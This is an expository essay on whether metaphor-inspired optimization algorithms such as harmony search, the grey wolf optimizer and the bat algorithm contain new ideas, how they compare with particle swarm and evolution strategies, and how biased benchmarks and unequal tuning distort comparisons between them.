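One claimed difference was that evolution strategies were meant for continuous variables and harmony search for discrete problems such as the travelling salesman. This is a difference in use, not necessarily in method, and it didn't last. Sörensen quotes a sentence from the harmony search literature in which the program draws a note from the continuous range between 0 and 2π.

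Geem also compared algorithms to composers. Listeners may confuse Haydn with Mozart because both used sonata form, but nobody concludes that they were the same composer. Geem was right that similar algorithms aren't necessarily the same, but Weyland had claimed that the right choices within an evolution strategy produce harmony search exactly, not just something similar.

Geem's best argument was about those choices. Geem later read Beyer and Schwefel's introduction to evolution strategies and found that its (μ+1) version picks two parents at random and combines them. Geem was right that harmony search never picks two parents, since each variable can come from a different stored solution, so it is not a special case of that version. But it does fit a wider family in which an offspring can inherit from any number of parents, and that idea was not new either. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues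 list recombination of "two or more parents" among the usual parts of an evolution strategy, and the method that Simon's team recognized in biogeography-based optimization, which recombines values from across the population, dates from the 1960s.

The exchange did not visibly harm harmony search, and search hits for it kept increasing. *Salp Swarm Optimization* (2021), a critical review of another animal algorithm, found harmony search still in wide use and concluded that metaphors were still misleading practitioners. Popularity is weak evidence of performance, though Geem could reply that survival of the fittest predicts this continued use. In Geem's own field, water distribution networks, a rule that fits in one paragraph was competitive with far more elaborate methods.

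### What counts as a contribution

Sörensen's essay, which appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2015, uses harmony search as its main example in a broader argument. It opens with an imaginary article in *Nature* on a "food-based theory" of particle physics, in which quarks are "meat", leptons are "vegetables", and an atom is a "dish" made of both. Physicists would ask what the article added to existing knowledge and object to losing a vocabulary that everyone understands. Sörensen wants optimization researchers to react the same way, and states that renaming existing concepts does not count as a contribution.

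A new component does count as a contribution, as does an explanation of why a method works on a particular kind of problem. One example of a new component is the idea behind variable neighbourhood search, which escapes from a local optimum by switching to a different kind of small change. Sörensen therefore asks researchers to take their methods apart, say where each part has appeared before and how they adapted it, and remove any part that doesn't help. Without this last step, they end up with "Frankenstein methods", which have so many parts that nobody knows which ones matter.

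This also answers Geem's argument about performance. If a method wins and nobody knows why, the next researcher can't tell which part of it to reuse or whether it will win on a different problem.

By the same reasoning, the names of algorithms matter less, even the respectable ones. Sörensen asks whether an "evolutionary algorithm" with eight kinds of local search should be called variable neighbourhood search, and considers the choice a matter of taste. In a study of vehicle routing, Sörensen and colleagues found that almost all the good methods used several kinds of small change, whatever their authors called them. By this standard, a critic of the grey wolf optimizer need only ask whether it introduced a new component or a new explanation, and doesn't have to prove that it "is" particle swarm optimization.

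### The grey wolf optimizer in standard notation

The grey wolf optimizer keeps a set of candidate solutions and picks out the three best in each round, b₁, b₂ and b₃. Its inventors call them the alpha, beta and delta wolves. For every solution x, the program calculates one point from each of the three:

sₖ = bₖ − φ(2r − 1) × |2q·bₖ − x|, for k = 1, 2, 3

It then moves the solution to the average of these points:

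x ← (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)/3

Here r and q are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program redraws for each point and each variable, and φ falls steadily from 2 to 0 during the run.

In an example with one variable, a solution is at 4 and the three best are at 1, 2 and 3. Halfway through the run, φ = 1. If q is 0.5 each time, the distances in the formula are 3, 2 and 1. If 2r − 1 is then 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the three points are −0.5, 3 and 3, and the solution moves to their average, about 1.83. Near the end of the run φ is almost 0, so every solution moves to about 2, the average of the three best. The factor 2q also makes the size of the steps depend on the distance from zero, which is a source of centre bias (a built-in pull towards the middle of the search region).

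Camacho-Villalón and colleagues compare this with Standard PSO 2011, a revised reference version of particle swarm optimization. That version also averages three points, but it calculates them from the particle's current position x, its own best position p and its neighbourhood's best position g:

P = x + r₁(p − x)

L = x + r₂(g − x)

c = (x + P + L)/3

The program picks a random point x′ from a sphere around c that just reaches the particle, and then updates the velocity and the position:

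v ← ωv + x′ − x

x ← x + v

For a particle at 4, with its own best position at 3 and the group's best at 1, random factors of 1 give the points 4, 3 and 1. Their mean, c, is about 2.67. The program picks a point within 1.33 of c and adds part of the particle's old velocity.

Both methods therefore place three points around good solutions and use their average to decide where to go next. The differences are easy to list:

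- All the wolves follow the same three solutions, whereas each particle uses its own position, its own memory and its neighbourhood's best.
- The wolves have no velocity and don't remember their own best positions.
- A wolf moves to the average itself, and a particle moves to a random point near it.
- The wolves have an extra random term that shrinks over the run.

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues point to another family, the simple dynamic swarms that Peña described in 2008, as a precedent for the missing velocity and the direct move to the average. These swarms use the rule x ← x + ε(y − x), where x is a particle's position and y is a weighted average of other positions in the swarm. If ε is 1, the particle moves to y. If y is computed from three points instead of two, with equal weights, it is the wolves' average.

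As Camacho-Villalón and colleagues read the original paper, the first version of the optimizer lacked the extra random term and tended to get stuck, so the inventors added it. They explained it as wolves leaving to look for better prey, although searching was not among the seven steps of a wolf hunt that they had listed. The algorithm uses only two of those steps. Randomness that declines on a schedule was already the central idea of simulated annealing in 1983.

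The critics title their section on these equations "The grey wolf optimizer is PSO", which overstates the result. No choice of settings turns Standard PSO 2011 into the grey wolf optimizer, and the optimizer matches simple dynamic swarms only if the three points come from its own formula. The narrower claim, that each part has a close precedent, is much better supported. In 2026 Camacho-Villalón and colleagues were more cautious, calling the algorithm's behaviour "remarkably similar" to that of a particle swarm.

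### Verdicts on six more algorithms

The same critics analysed five other algorithms in their 2022 paper, and cuckoo search separately (Camacho-Villalón, 2022). Several of the older methods in their comparisons are variants of particle swarm optimization. The extrapolation swarm has no personal memory and sets its step size with an exponential function. In the fully informed swarm, all of a particle's neighbours influence it, instead of only the best one. Differential evolution, in the last row, alters a solution by adding the difference between two others.

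| Algorithm | What it does in standard terms | Closest older methods, according to the critics | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moth-flame, 2015 | Moves each solution around a stored best solution, chosen by rank | Extrapolation swarm, 2007; ranking selection in evolutionary algorithms | How solutions get their guides; the step formula |
| Whale, 2016 | Chooses between moves around the best solution and around a random one | Standard PSO 2011; extrapolation swarm | The switching between rules; no velocity |
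| Firefly, 2009 | Moves each solution towards every better one in turn, with some noise | Simple dynamic swarms, 2008; extrapolation swarm; fully informed swarm, 2004 | The pull depends on the distance between solutions |
| Bat, 2010 | Moves solutions towards the best one with momentum, and sometimes tries a point near it | Particle swarm with inertia weight, 1998; simulated annealing, 1983 | The rule for accepting the extra point |
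| Antlion, 2015 | Averages altered copies of two good solutions and keeps the best of old and new | (μ+λ) evolution strategy, 1981 | Mutation comes before recombination and uses a rescaled random walk |
| Cuckoo, 2009 | Alters solutions at random and by using differences between other solutions | Evolution strategies; differential evolution, 1997 | The combination of the two |

Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that none of the six algorithms in their 2022 paper "proposes a single new idea". The equations they present mostly support this, but two of the matches with older methods are looser than they suggest.

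They write that setting two values in the extrapolation swarm produces the moth-flame rule, apart from the choice of guide. With those values, the extrapolation swarm moves a solution from x to g + F(g − x), where g is the guide and F is an exponential that never falls below 1. The solution therefore always lands on the other side of the guide, at least as far from it as before. The moth-flame rule moves the solution to g + e^δ cos(2πδ) × |g − x|, where δ is partly random. The factor e^δ cos(2πδ) can be positive, negative or close to zero, so the solution can land on either side of the guide or right next to it.

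The bat algorithm also borrows less from simulated annealing than it appears to. When it tries a point near the best solution, it never accepts a worse one and rejects some improvements, whereas annealing accepts every improvement and sometimes a worse point. The two methods share little more than a number that shrinks by a constant factor. The cosine and the rule for discarding improvements are minor inventions, but they do make the new algorithms different from the old ones.

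*Mitigating Metaphors*, an independent check, translated the most widely cited algorithms of the previous 20 years into standard terms. It found that few introduced fundamentally new concepts and most reassembled existing ones. It also compared the swarm-like algorithms with the many variants of particle swarm optimization and found few real novelties, though particle swarm researchers had not always published an idea first. This verdict is milder than "not a single new idea" and probably safer to apply to the literature as a whole.

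The analyses also cover only a small part of that literature. In 2026, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues named 15 algorithms that researchers had examined and found to be trivial modifications or rebrandings, out of more than 500. In 2022 they conceded that proving the same for most of the others would be very difficult, because there are so many and new ones keep appearing. The algorithms they chose were among the most cited, so the results show a good deal about what the field rewarded, but less about obscure algorithms that nobody has analyzed.

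### Four meanings of "the same"

When critics write that one algorithm "is" another, they can mean several things, and the evidence they need depends on which.

Two rules are *identical* if they make the same moves whenever they get the same random numbers. For example, the whale algorithm's formula for the spiral of bubbles around a whale's prey is exactly the one Mirjalili had used a year earlier for a moth's spiral around a lamp. The whale paper acknowledges the algorithm's similarity to the grey wolf optimizer but doesn't mention the moth algorithm.

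A method is a *special case* of another if some choice of settings in the general method reproduces it. The bat algorithm's velocity rule is a special case of the standard particle swarm equation. Setting the inertia weight ω to 1 and the pull towards a particle's own best position to 0 reduces that equation to v ← v + r₂(g − x), which is the bat rule with a minimum "frequency" of 0. Harmony search is a special case of an evolution strategy if that term means the wide family of methods. The breadth of the general method matters because almost any algorithm is a special case of a sufficiently broad framework.

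The grey wolf optimizer is a *small variant*. No older method reproduces it under any settings, but each of its parts resembles something already published. Experts can reasonably disagree about how close the resemblance must be for a method to count as a small variant.

*Similar behaviour* means that the programs do similar things when they run. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different steps, so similar behaviour doesn't prove that the equations match. Programs with nearly identical equations can also behave differently, because a small change can determine whether a search converges or diverges.

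Weyland and Camacho-Villalón's group base their arguments on the equations to determine whether an algorithm contains a new idea. Some researchers who are more cautious about calling algorithms the same want evidence from actual runs.

### A behavioural test

In March 2026, Fister, Hozjan and colleagues proposed a test for whether two metaheuristics are equivalent in *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics*. They say they accept the critics' theoretical foundations, and they don't defend the proliferation of metaphor-named algorithms. But they object that critics declare "The algorithm A is B" without running both algorithms or stating the conditions under which the claim holds.

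Their procedure has one algorithm imitate another. They run the first algorithm with fixed settings and, in every generation, measure four properties of the whole set of solutions, such as its diversity and average objective value. They also measure four properties of each solution over the whole run, such as how far it travelled and how winding its path was. With 500 generations and 20 solutions, this gives 2,080 numbers. A differential evolution program then adjusts the second algorithm's settings to make its numbers as similar as possible to those of the first.

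The measure of similarity is the cosine. For two lists A and B, it is

(A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

where A · B is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the length of A as a vector. The cosine is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other. Fister and colleagues call two algorithms equivalent if their lists differ by less than 1 per cent on this measure, which means a similarity above 0.99.

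They tested five established algorithms and one modified version on the Sphere function, the sum of the squares of the variables, here with ten variables. Each comparison used 151 random starting points and about 1.5 million runs. These are some of the average similarities:

| Algorithm to imitate | Algorithm with adjustable settings | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated particle swarm | Accelerated firefly | 1.000 |
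| Particle swarm | Accelerated particle swarm | 0.986 |
| Particle swarm | Bat | 0.957 |
| Particle swarm | Firefly | 0.183 |
| Particle swarm | Firefly with a new selection rule | 0.708 |
| Bat | Particle swarm | 0.727 |

Only the first pair passed. Fister and colleagues conclude that matching behaviour is hard to get, at least with limited computing power, and that "the bat algorithm is particle swarm optimization" can't be accepted as a general statement.

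### How well the reply holds up

Fister and colleagues present their criterion as "Theorem 1", but it works as a definition, because it only stipulates what "equivalent" will mean and doesn't derive a conclusion from assumptions. The 1 per cent threshold doesn't follow from the mathematics either. A separate definition of "strong" equivalence requires every entry in the two lists to match exactly.

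The one pair that passed didn't need an experiment. The accelerated particle swarm updates a solution by

x ← (1 − β)x + βg + α(ε − ½)

and the accelerated firefly algorithm by

x ← x + β(g − x) + α(ε − ½)

where g is the best solution so far, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and α and β are settings. Multiplying out β(g − x) in the second line gives βg − βx, and collecting the terms in x gives the first line. Fister and colleagues point out this rearrangement themselves. The perfect score therefore confirms that their software works, and the pair is a clean example of what the critics complain about: one equation with two animals attached.

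The test of the bat algorithm had a more serious problem. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had claimed that the velocity rules coincide when the inertia weight is 1 and there is no pull towards a particle's own best position. Fister and colleagues varied the inertia weight only between 0.4 and 0.9, and both pulls only between 1.5 and 2.5, so their search could never reach those settings. Their printed bat equation also has x − g where the critics have g − x, so with positive frequencies it would push solutions away from the best one. If their program used the printed sign, they tested a different algorithm from the one the critics analysed.

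They concede part of this in the paper, writing that "the algorithms can behave equivalently" if one switches off the bat algorithm's two extra components and reduces one of the particle swarm's pulls to 0. They give no similarity score for this case, but the concession comes close to the critics' position that the bat algorithm consists of a simplified particle swarm and an added acceptance rule.

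The scores also depend on which algorithm imitates which. The similarity was 0.957 when the bat algorithm imitated the particle swarm, but only 0.727 when the roles were reversed. Equivalence should hold in both directions, but the procedure measures how well one algorithm, within the permitted settings, can copy a single example of another. This is closer to testing whether one algorithm is a special case of another.

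Other measures in the same paper give different answers. With the particle swarm as the model, a measure based on percentage errors rated every algorithm as nearly the same, with scores above 0.999, including the firefly algorithm, whose cosine was 0.183. Three machine-learning classifiers distinguished every algorithm from the particle swarm without a mistake, even the accelerated version, whose cosine was 0.986.

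Different behaviour on a single problem is enough to show that two programs don't always behave alike, even when the problem is the Sphere function, a smooth bowl with a single lowest point and about the easiest problem there is. If they had behaved alike on it, that would have proved little about harder problems. The original firefly algorithm hardly solved it, with an average result more than 6,000 away from the optimum, while the particle swarm came within 0.0001. When Fister and colleagues gave the firefly algorithm an old component, a rule that replaces a solution only with a better one, its similarity to the particle swarm rose from 0.183 to 0.708. Much of the difference in behaviour therefore came from that one missing rule.

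Fister and colleagues are right that critics should say exactly what they mean by "is", and doing so would improve the moth-flame and grey wolf comparisons. But a difference in behaviour doesn't make an algorithm new. The original particle swarm and the version with Clerc's stable settings search very differently, although they use the same equations with different numbers. Fister and colleagues write that, in this field, a different parameter setting already defines a new algorithm. By that definition, even changing ω in the third decimal place would produce a new algorithm.

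## Weak comparisons and biased test functions

An algorithm that contains nothing new could still be worth using if it outperformed other algorithms, which is how Geem defended harmony search. But inventors decide which algorithms to compare theirs with, how carefully to tune them and which problems to test them on. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) notes that in many papers the inventors put together the set of test functions themselves. Sörensen points out that they can also choose the measure of performance. One algorithm may have the best average result, another may break a record and a third may match the largest number of records, so all three inventors can claim that theirs performed best.

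### Water networks and other easy problems

The designer of a water distribution network has to choose a diameter for every pipe so that the network costs as little as possible and still delivers enough water. *Optimisation of gravity-fed water distribution network design* (De Corte and Sörensen, 2013) reviewed 30 years of algorithms for this problem. According to Sörensen, researchers had tested these algorithms on only three or four very small networks, and every algorithm did very well on them.

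The University of Exeter's *Towards the best-Known approximation to the true Pareto front* gives the sizes of the field's common benchmarks. The two-loop network has eight pipes with 14 possible diameters each, or about 1.5 billion designs. A computer that simulated 10,000 designs a second could check them all in under two days, without a metaheuristic. The Hanoi network has 34 pipes with six possible diameters each, or about 3 × 10²⁶ designs, which is far too many to check this way.

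If every method gets close to the best known cost, the test can't rank them. Three or four networks are also too few for a statistical comparison. If two methods are equally good and never tie, each has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6 per cent) of winning on all four networks, so even that result would miss the usual 5 per cent standard for significance.

On such a test, it is less surprising that the one-paragraph rule kept up with far more elaborate algorithms. De Corte and Sörensen later presented a simple method of their own in *An iterated local search algorithm for water distribution network design optimization* (2016). They chose its settings by testing every combination of the values they were considering, and they also ran it on a broad set of much harder artificial networks. Although they now had an algorithm to promote, they claimed only that it was at least as good as the best published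 methods and much simpler.

Mathematical test functions can also be too easy. In *Large-scale Benchmarking of Metaphor-based Optimization Heuristics*, Vermetten, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tested 294 programs on 24 functions with 2, 5, 10 and 20 variables, in about 1.4 million runs. On the Sphere function and a simple slope, a large share of the programs reached the same result after 10,000 evaluations per variable, so a perfect score on the Sphere function is very weak evidence for a new algorithm.

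Vermetten and colleagues also included a program that picks solutions at random. On one function, it beat over 30 per cent of the other programs. Some programs lost to it on all 24 functions with two variables, probably because their code was faulty. An inventor who compares a new method only with other weak methods would not notice the problem.

### Opponents from the same family

A competition at the 2005 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) gave researchers a common set of 25 test functions and a clear winner, IPOP-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which variables to change together and restarts with a larger population. *Since CEC 2005 competition on real-parameter optimisation* (García-Martínez, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2017) examined whether later methods had improved on IPOP-CMA-ES. The researchers ran five algorithms published between 2009 and 2011 in the field's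 most prominent journal under the 2005 competition's rules, with 10, 30 and 50 variables.

They compared the results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each pair of methods, it ranks the 25 functions by the size of the difference in results, from 1 for the smallest to 25 for the largest. Each method then gets the ranks of the functions on which it did better. The ranks add up to 325, or to 300 if one function ends in a tie and drops out. In this table, the first number in each pair belongs to the 2005 winner:

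| Opponent | 10 variables | 30 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADE, 2009 | 263–37 | 217–83 | 205–120 |
| JADE, 2009 | 298–27 | 216.5–108.5 | 217–108 |
| DEGL, 2009 | 325–0 | 277–48 | 276–49 |
| Frankenstein's PSO, 2009 | 278–22 | 286.5–38.5 | 276–24 |
| OLPSO, 2011 | 310–15 | 325–0 | 281–44 |

The older method did better in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of them. The other four involved SADE and JADE with 30 and 50 variables.

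García-Martínez and colleagues then charted which algorithms researchers had compared with each other. Papers since 2005 had included seven competing algorithms on average, but the algorithms fell into two groups with very few comparisons between them. Only two of the later papers included the 2005 winner, and one of those used different test functions.

A family of methods can seem to progress while still lagging behind others if researchers compare each new method only with its relatives. In 2015 the same journal published a new way of recombining solutions that improved each of five versions of differential evolution. García-Martínez and colleagues ran the five improved versions against the 2005 winner, which still came out ahead, though not always significantly.

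The five algorithms in the table are variants of differential evolution and particle swarm optimization, and none is based on a new metaphor, so weak comparisons were also common in the more respectable part of the field. Frankenstein's PSO came from a team that included Dorigo and Stützle, who later became leading critics of metaphor-named algorithms.

Five papers are a small sample, and the 2005 functions may suit the method that won on them. Losing to an older method also doesn't prove that a new idea is worthless. JADE lost to IPOP-CMA-ES in this test, but other researchers developed it into SHADE in 2013 and L-SHADE in 2014. At each step they compared the new version with its predecessor and other modern algorithms, and L-SHADE won the 2014 competition. García-Martínez and colleagues call this an example of real progress, although they would have liked to see algorithms from other families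 included.

### The same tuning for everyone

An inventor usually spends weeks adjusting a new algorithm, then runs the competing algorithms with the settings from their original papers. Ma and colleagues tried to remove this advantage when they compared 11 new algorithms, most of them highly cited, with four recent versions of differential evolution and evolution strategies. They tuned all 15 with irace, a program that tries many settings, drops those that do badly and looks for better ones near those that remain.

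The tuning changed some algorithms a great deal. In an improved version of the sine cosine algorithm, irace lowered one probability from its default of 0.8 to 0.07 for problems with 10 variables, 0.03 for 30 and 0.01 for 50. With the default, a researcher would have tested quite a different search method.

Ma and colleagues ran the tuned algorithms on the 30 functions of the 2017 CEC competition, with 10, 30 and 50 variables. They allowed 10,000 evaluations per variable and averaged the results over 31 runs. Only one of the new algorithms, the "effective butterfly optimizer", was competitive with the four established ones. With 30 variables, it beat the weakest of the four on 21 of the 30 functions and the strongest on five. An algorithm based on how people gain and share knowledge beat the weakest on 15 and the strongest on two. The ten losing algorithms were generally slower and less reliable,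 though several won on some functions.

The full name of the butterfly optimizer mentions covariance matrix adaptation, the technique behind the 2005 winner, so its good results may be due to that technique rather than the butterfly metaphor. Ma and colleagues also tuned the algorithms on functions from the same set they used for the final scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well the settings would work on other problems. But all 15 algorithms had this advantage, so it can't easily explain why ten of the new ones lost.

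### Test functions with the answer in the middle

A comparison against strong algorithms with equal tuning can still mislead if the best solution always lies in the same special place. *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (Kůdela, 2023) examined 13 test functions that inventors of algorithms have used for decades. Eight have their lowest point where every variable is zero, which is also the middle of the permitted range. Four have it within one unit of zero in every variable. Only one, Schwefel 2.26, has it far from the middle, at about 421 in a range from −500 to 500.

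A program could therefore solve eight of the 13 functions perfectly by evaluating only the middle point. It would also do fairly well on some of the others. The Rosenbrock function has its minimum value of 0 where every variable equals 1, and its value at the middle point is 29. Basic differential evolution still averaged 609 on this function after 50,000 evaluations.

### Why the grey wolf optimizer does well near zero

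The grey wolf optimizer has no explicit instruction to check the middle, but its formula gives zero a special role. Kůdela doesn't work through the formula, and the numbers below are a separate illustration. With the formula's two random factors shortened to A and C, the trial point for one variable and one leading solution, b, is

s = b − A × |C·b − x|

where x is the current solution, C lies between 0 and 2, and A lies between −φ and φ, a range that shrinks to nothing during the run. Suppose that A is 0.5 and C is 1.5. If the solution and its leader are both at 20, the trial point is

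20 − 0.5 × |1.5 × 20 − 20| = 20 − 5 = 15

If both are at 0, it is

0 − 0.5 × |1.5 × 0 − 0| = 0

In both cases the solution is exactly where its leader is, but the formula moves it at 20 and not at 0. Without the factor C, it wouldn't move in either case, and the position of zero would make no difference.

A is just as likely to be −0.5, which would move the solution from 20 to 25, so the formula doesn't pull every solution towards zero at every step. But the steps are proportional to the distance from zero, so a step down followed by a step up doesn't lead back to the start. Each step here changes that distance by a quarter, so if the leaders follow, the solution goes from 20 to 15 and then only to 18.75. Even random steps therefore tend to move solutions towards zero.

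If the function's lowest point is also at zero, the downward steps produce better solutions, which become the new leaders. Starting from 20, the search takes 75 downward steps of this size to get within 10⁻⁸ of zero. The steps shrink automatically as the search approaches zero, which a precise search requires.

Now suppose the lowest point is at 20. The formula keeps moving solutions away after they reach it, so they can settle only as φ falls. Even when φ is 0.01, a trial point can land up to 0.2 away from the answer. The optimizer has lost most of its precision, although its code is the same and the problem is nearly the same.

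Strictly speaking, this is a bias towards zero, which helps only because the classic test functions put zero in the middle of the range. For a variable that runs from 0 to 100, the formula would be biased towards the lower edge. A real centre bias could be sensible if engineers always put their best guess in the middle, but the inventor would have to state this assumption, and a fair comparison would give the competing algorithms the same information.

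### Kůdela's test of 90 methods

Kůdela tested for this bias by shifting the functions. Each method first had to minimize the 13 functions with 30 variables and at most 50,000 evaluations. Kůdela averaged the error over 20 runs and counted anything below 10⁻⁸ as 10⁻⁸. The method then had to minimize the same functions shifted by 10 per cent of the search range. For the Sphere function, whose variables range from −100 to 100, this is a shift of 20 in every variable.

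Dividing the average error after the shift by the error before it gives a ratio ρ for each function. A method without a bias should have ratios close to 1, because the shifted problem is hardly any harder. The method's score is the geometric mean of the 13 ratios:

(ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ₁₃)^(1/13)

Kůdela counts a score above 10 as evidence of centre bias. The score is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a single extreme ratio. An algorithm based on satin bowerbirds had a ratio of almost 50,000 on one function but a score of 3.95. Without that function, its score would be about 1.8.

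The 90 methods came from a Python library called Mealpy and from code that programmers had shared on the MathWorks website. Of these, 47 scored above 10. These are some of the scores:

| Method | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moth-flame | 2015 | 0.17 |
| Particle swarm | 1995 | 0.97 |
| Harmony search | 2001 | 0.997 |
| Cuckoo search | 2009 | 1.10 |
| Bat | 2010 | 1.44 |
| Whale | 2016 | 1,870 |
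| Runge Kutta optimizer | 2021 | 73,600 |
| Harris hawks | 2019 | 162,000 |
| Grey wolf | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Arithmetic optimization | 2021 | about 10 billion |

The earliest method to fail was teaching-learning-based optimization from 2012, followed by wind-driven optimization in 2013 and the grey wolf optimizer in 2014. In the five years before the study, the share of new methods that were biased rose sharply to a large majority. Other researchers had described the grey wolf optimizer's defect in 2019, but Kůdela notes that inventors still compared their new methods with it, even on functions that suit its bias.

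Most inventors of biased methods had produced only one or two. The exception was a group around Seyedali Mirjalili, Amir Gandomi and Ali Asghar Heidari, to which Kůdela attributes 20 of the 47. Kůdela writes of methods that "utilize this flaw to appear competitive", which sounds like an accusation, but we can't tell from the scores what the inventors intended. An inventor who tries many formulas on the classic functions and keeps the one with the best results will tend to end up with a biased one, even without meaning to.

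### Unoriginal, biased, or both

Copying and centre bias often occur separately in Kůdela's results, although some critics treat metaphor-named algorithms as if they all had the same faults. Critics describe harmony search and cuckoo search as reworked evolution strategies, but neither showed centre bias. Of the six algorithms in Camacho-Villalón and colleagues' 2022 paper, the moth-flame, firefly, bat and antlion algorithms passed Kůdela's test, and the grey wolf and whale algorithms failed.

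An unoriginal algorithm can also perform well, because a copy of a good method should work about as well as the original. Cuckoo search did especially well in the experiment by Vermetten and colleagues, who accept that it contains nothing new. An engineer who already uses it has no urgent reason to stop, but one who uses the grey wolf optimizer should at least check how it behaves when the solution is far from zero.

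The Runge Kutta optimizer shows that avoiding metaphors doesn't prevent centre bias. It is named after a standard family of methods for solving differential equations. The abstract of the 2021 paper that introduced it dismisses metaphor-based optimizers as "pseudo-novel" and criticizes "biased verification methods on easy problems". On the Rastrigin function, which has many local optima and its lowest point at zero, the new optimizer's error was below 10⁻⁸. After that lowest point was shifted, the error was about 30.

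Kůdela's figures also show that shifting the test functions can reverse a comparison. On the original functions, the Runge Kutta optimizer beat L-SHADE, the 2014 competition winner, on six of the 13, tied with it on four and lost on three. On the shifted functions, it lost on all 13. A researcher who used only the original functions would have concluded that the new method was slightly better.

Arithmetic optimization, the gradient-based optimizer and the sine cosine algorithm, which supposedly have mathematical origins, also failed. Describing an algorithm without an animal metaphor makes it easier to read but doesn't improve the experiments used to test it.

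### How far to trust the scores

The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but changing it would make little difference. Lowering it to 5 would have flagged 49 methods, and raising it to 100 would have flagged 41. The six methods between 10 and 100, including the salp swarm algorithm at 22.8, are the doubtful cases.

A more serious limitation is that the score measures how much a method depends on the position of the solution, not how good the method is. The Runge Kutta optimizer's error was 130 times larger on the shifted Sphere function than on the original, but still only about 0.000001. It also beat basic differential evolution on 11 of the 13 shifted functions. The scores don't support a conclusion as broad as Kůdela's, that biased methods "cannot be considered as efficient algorithms" and that nobody should use them. They do show that a biased method's wins on the classic functions are worthless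 as evidence, and that it needs new tests against strong methods.

Ma and colleagues provide some of those tests, because the lowest points of their functions were away from the middle. Three of the ten new algorithms that did badly there also failed Kůdela's test: the Aquila optimizer (with a score of 226,000), the equilibrium optimizer (4,650) and the marine predators algorithm (106). These three may have done badly partly because they lost an unfair advantage. That can't fully explain the results for all ten, since the knowledge-sharing algorithm also did badly, and Kůdela gave it a score of only 0.45.

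Scores far below 1 are also hard to interpret. The memetic algorithm scored 0.0017, which means its errors were typically about 600 times smaller after the shift. Kůdela looks only for scores above 10, so this algorithm passed, although its results depended heavily on where the solution was.

The scores also depend on how each algorithm was programmed. Kůdela took much of the code from Mealpy, and an error in that library could create a bias that the original algorithm didn't have, or remove one that it did. This is plausible because Vermetten and colleagues, using 139 programs from Mealpy and others from elsewhere, found that different versions of seemingly the same algorithm could perform very differently. The published formula explains the grey wolf optimizer's result, but this may not be true for all 47.

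Finally, a method can pass Kůdela's test and still be biased toward some regions. Kononova, Corne and colleagues (2015), in *Structural bias in population-based algorithms*, tested for this bias by replacing the objective function with random noise. Since noise contains no information about where to search, the best points from many runs of an unbiased method should be spread evenly over the range. Kononova and colleagues found signs of bias in a typical genetic algorithm and in particle swarm optimization, which both score close to 1 in Kůdela's table. They also found that a larger population made the bias worse, although researchers often enlarge the population to search more widely.

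These results are compatible, because moving the solution by a tenth of the range may not reveal a preference for edges or corners. Ma and colleagues compared shifted and unshifted versions of their functions and reported some bias towards the middle in all 15 algorithms, with the four established ones least affected.

Shifting a function also leaves its orientation unchanged. If its valleys run parallel to the axes, a method can do well by adjusting one variable at a time, but rotating the function removes this advantage. Novák, Bezděk and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)*, identify the rotations that the CEC organizers introduced in 2014 as a turning point. The rotations made particle swarms and genetic algorithms less effective, and versions of differential evolution dominated the competitions from then on.

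## Benchmarking reforms and their limits

Optimization researchers made several repairs to their experiments, including rotated test functions. Most of these made contests between algorithms fairer. An older, more radical proposal was to hold fewer contests and run more controlled experiments.

### Hooker's case against contests

In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) compared experiments on algorithms to track meets. An investigator races a new algorithm against known ones and publishes the result if the new one wins. Hooker's main objection was that the race shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Investigators pack their programs with every clever device they can think of, so nobody can tell which device made the winner faster.

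Comparisons between algorithms are also hard to make fair. Differences between computers are the smallest problem, because the experimenter can run everything on the same machine. It is much harder to decide how much tuning is legitimate, or how much work on a competitor's program would match the work on one's own. Using standard settings doesn't solve this, because no developer would choose ones that do badly on the accepted test problems.

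Those problems usually come from papers that introduced an algorithm, and the papers would not have appeared if the algorithm had failed on those problems. The accepted collection therefore favours problems that existing algorithms solve well. A new algorithm with different strengths then looks weak on it, and its inventor may never publish it. In Hooker's words, "problems begin to design algorithms". This can happen without anyone cheating, as in the simulation of competing laboratories.

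Hooker proposed changing one thing at a time instead. He and V. Vinay did this with programs that decide whether a list of logical formulas can all be true together. Such a program sets one variable to true or false, simplifies the formulas, and then picks another variable. Some rules for picking the variable work much better than others. Hooker and Vinay tested whether good rules work because they lead to subproblems that probably have a solution or because they simplify the subproblems as much as possible. They derived predictions from each explanation and ran plain programs that differed only in the rule. The results contradicted the first explanation and agreed with the second. Other researchers had already published faster programs, so the study contributed nothing if judged by speed alone.

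Hooker still thought contests were suitable for finished products. Kůdela's test for centre bias is a later example of the kind of experiment Hooker wanted, because it changed only the position of the solution. But most reformers tried to improve the contests.

### Shifts, rotations and instances

LaTorre, Molina and colleagues note in *Fairness in Bio-inspired Optimization Research* (2020) that the main test suites from the 2005 CEC competition onwards have shifted the lowest points of their functions to counter centre bias, and that later suites have also rotated more of the functions.

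To shift a function f, the organizers replace f(x) with f(x − o), where o is a fixed list of numbers. This moves the lowest point from zero to o.

A small example shows what rotation does. Suppose a program has to minimize x² + 100y², starts at x = 10 and y = 10, and adjusts one variable at a time. It sets x to 0, then y to 0, and has finished in two moves. Turning the function by 45 degrees changes the formula to

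50.5x² + 50.5y² − 99xy

The lowest point is still at zero. But while y is 10, the best value for x is about 9.8, and once x is there, the best value for y is about 9.6. Each move now brings the program only about 2 per cent closer to the solution, so it needs nearly 350 moves to cut the distance by a factor of a thousand.

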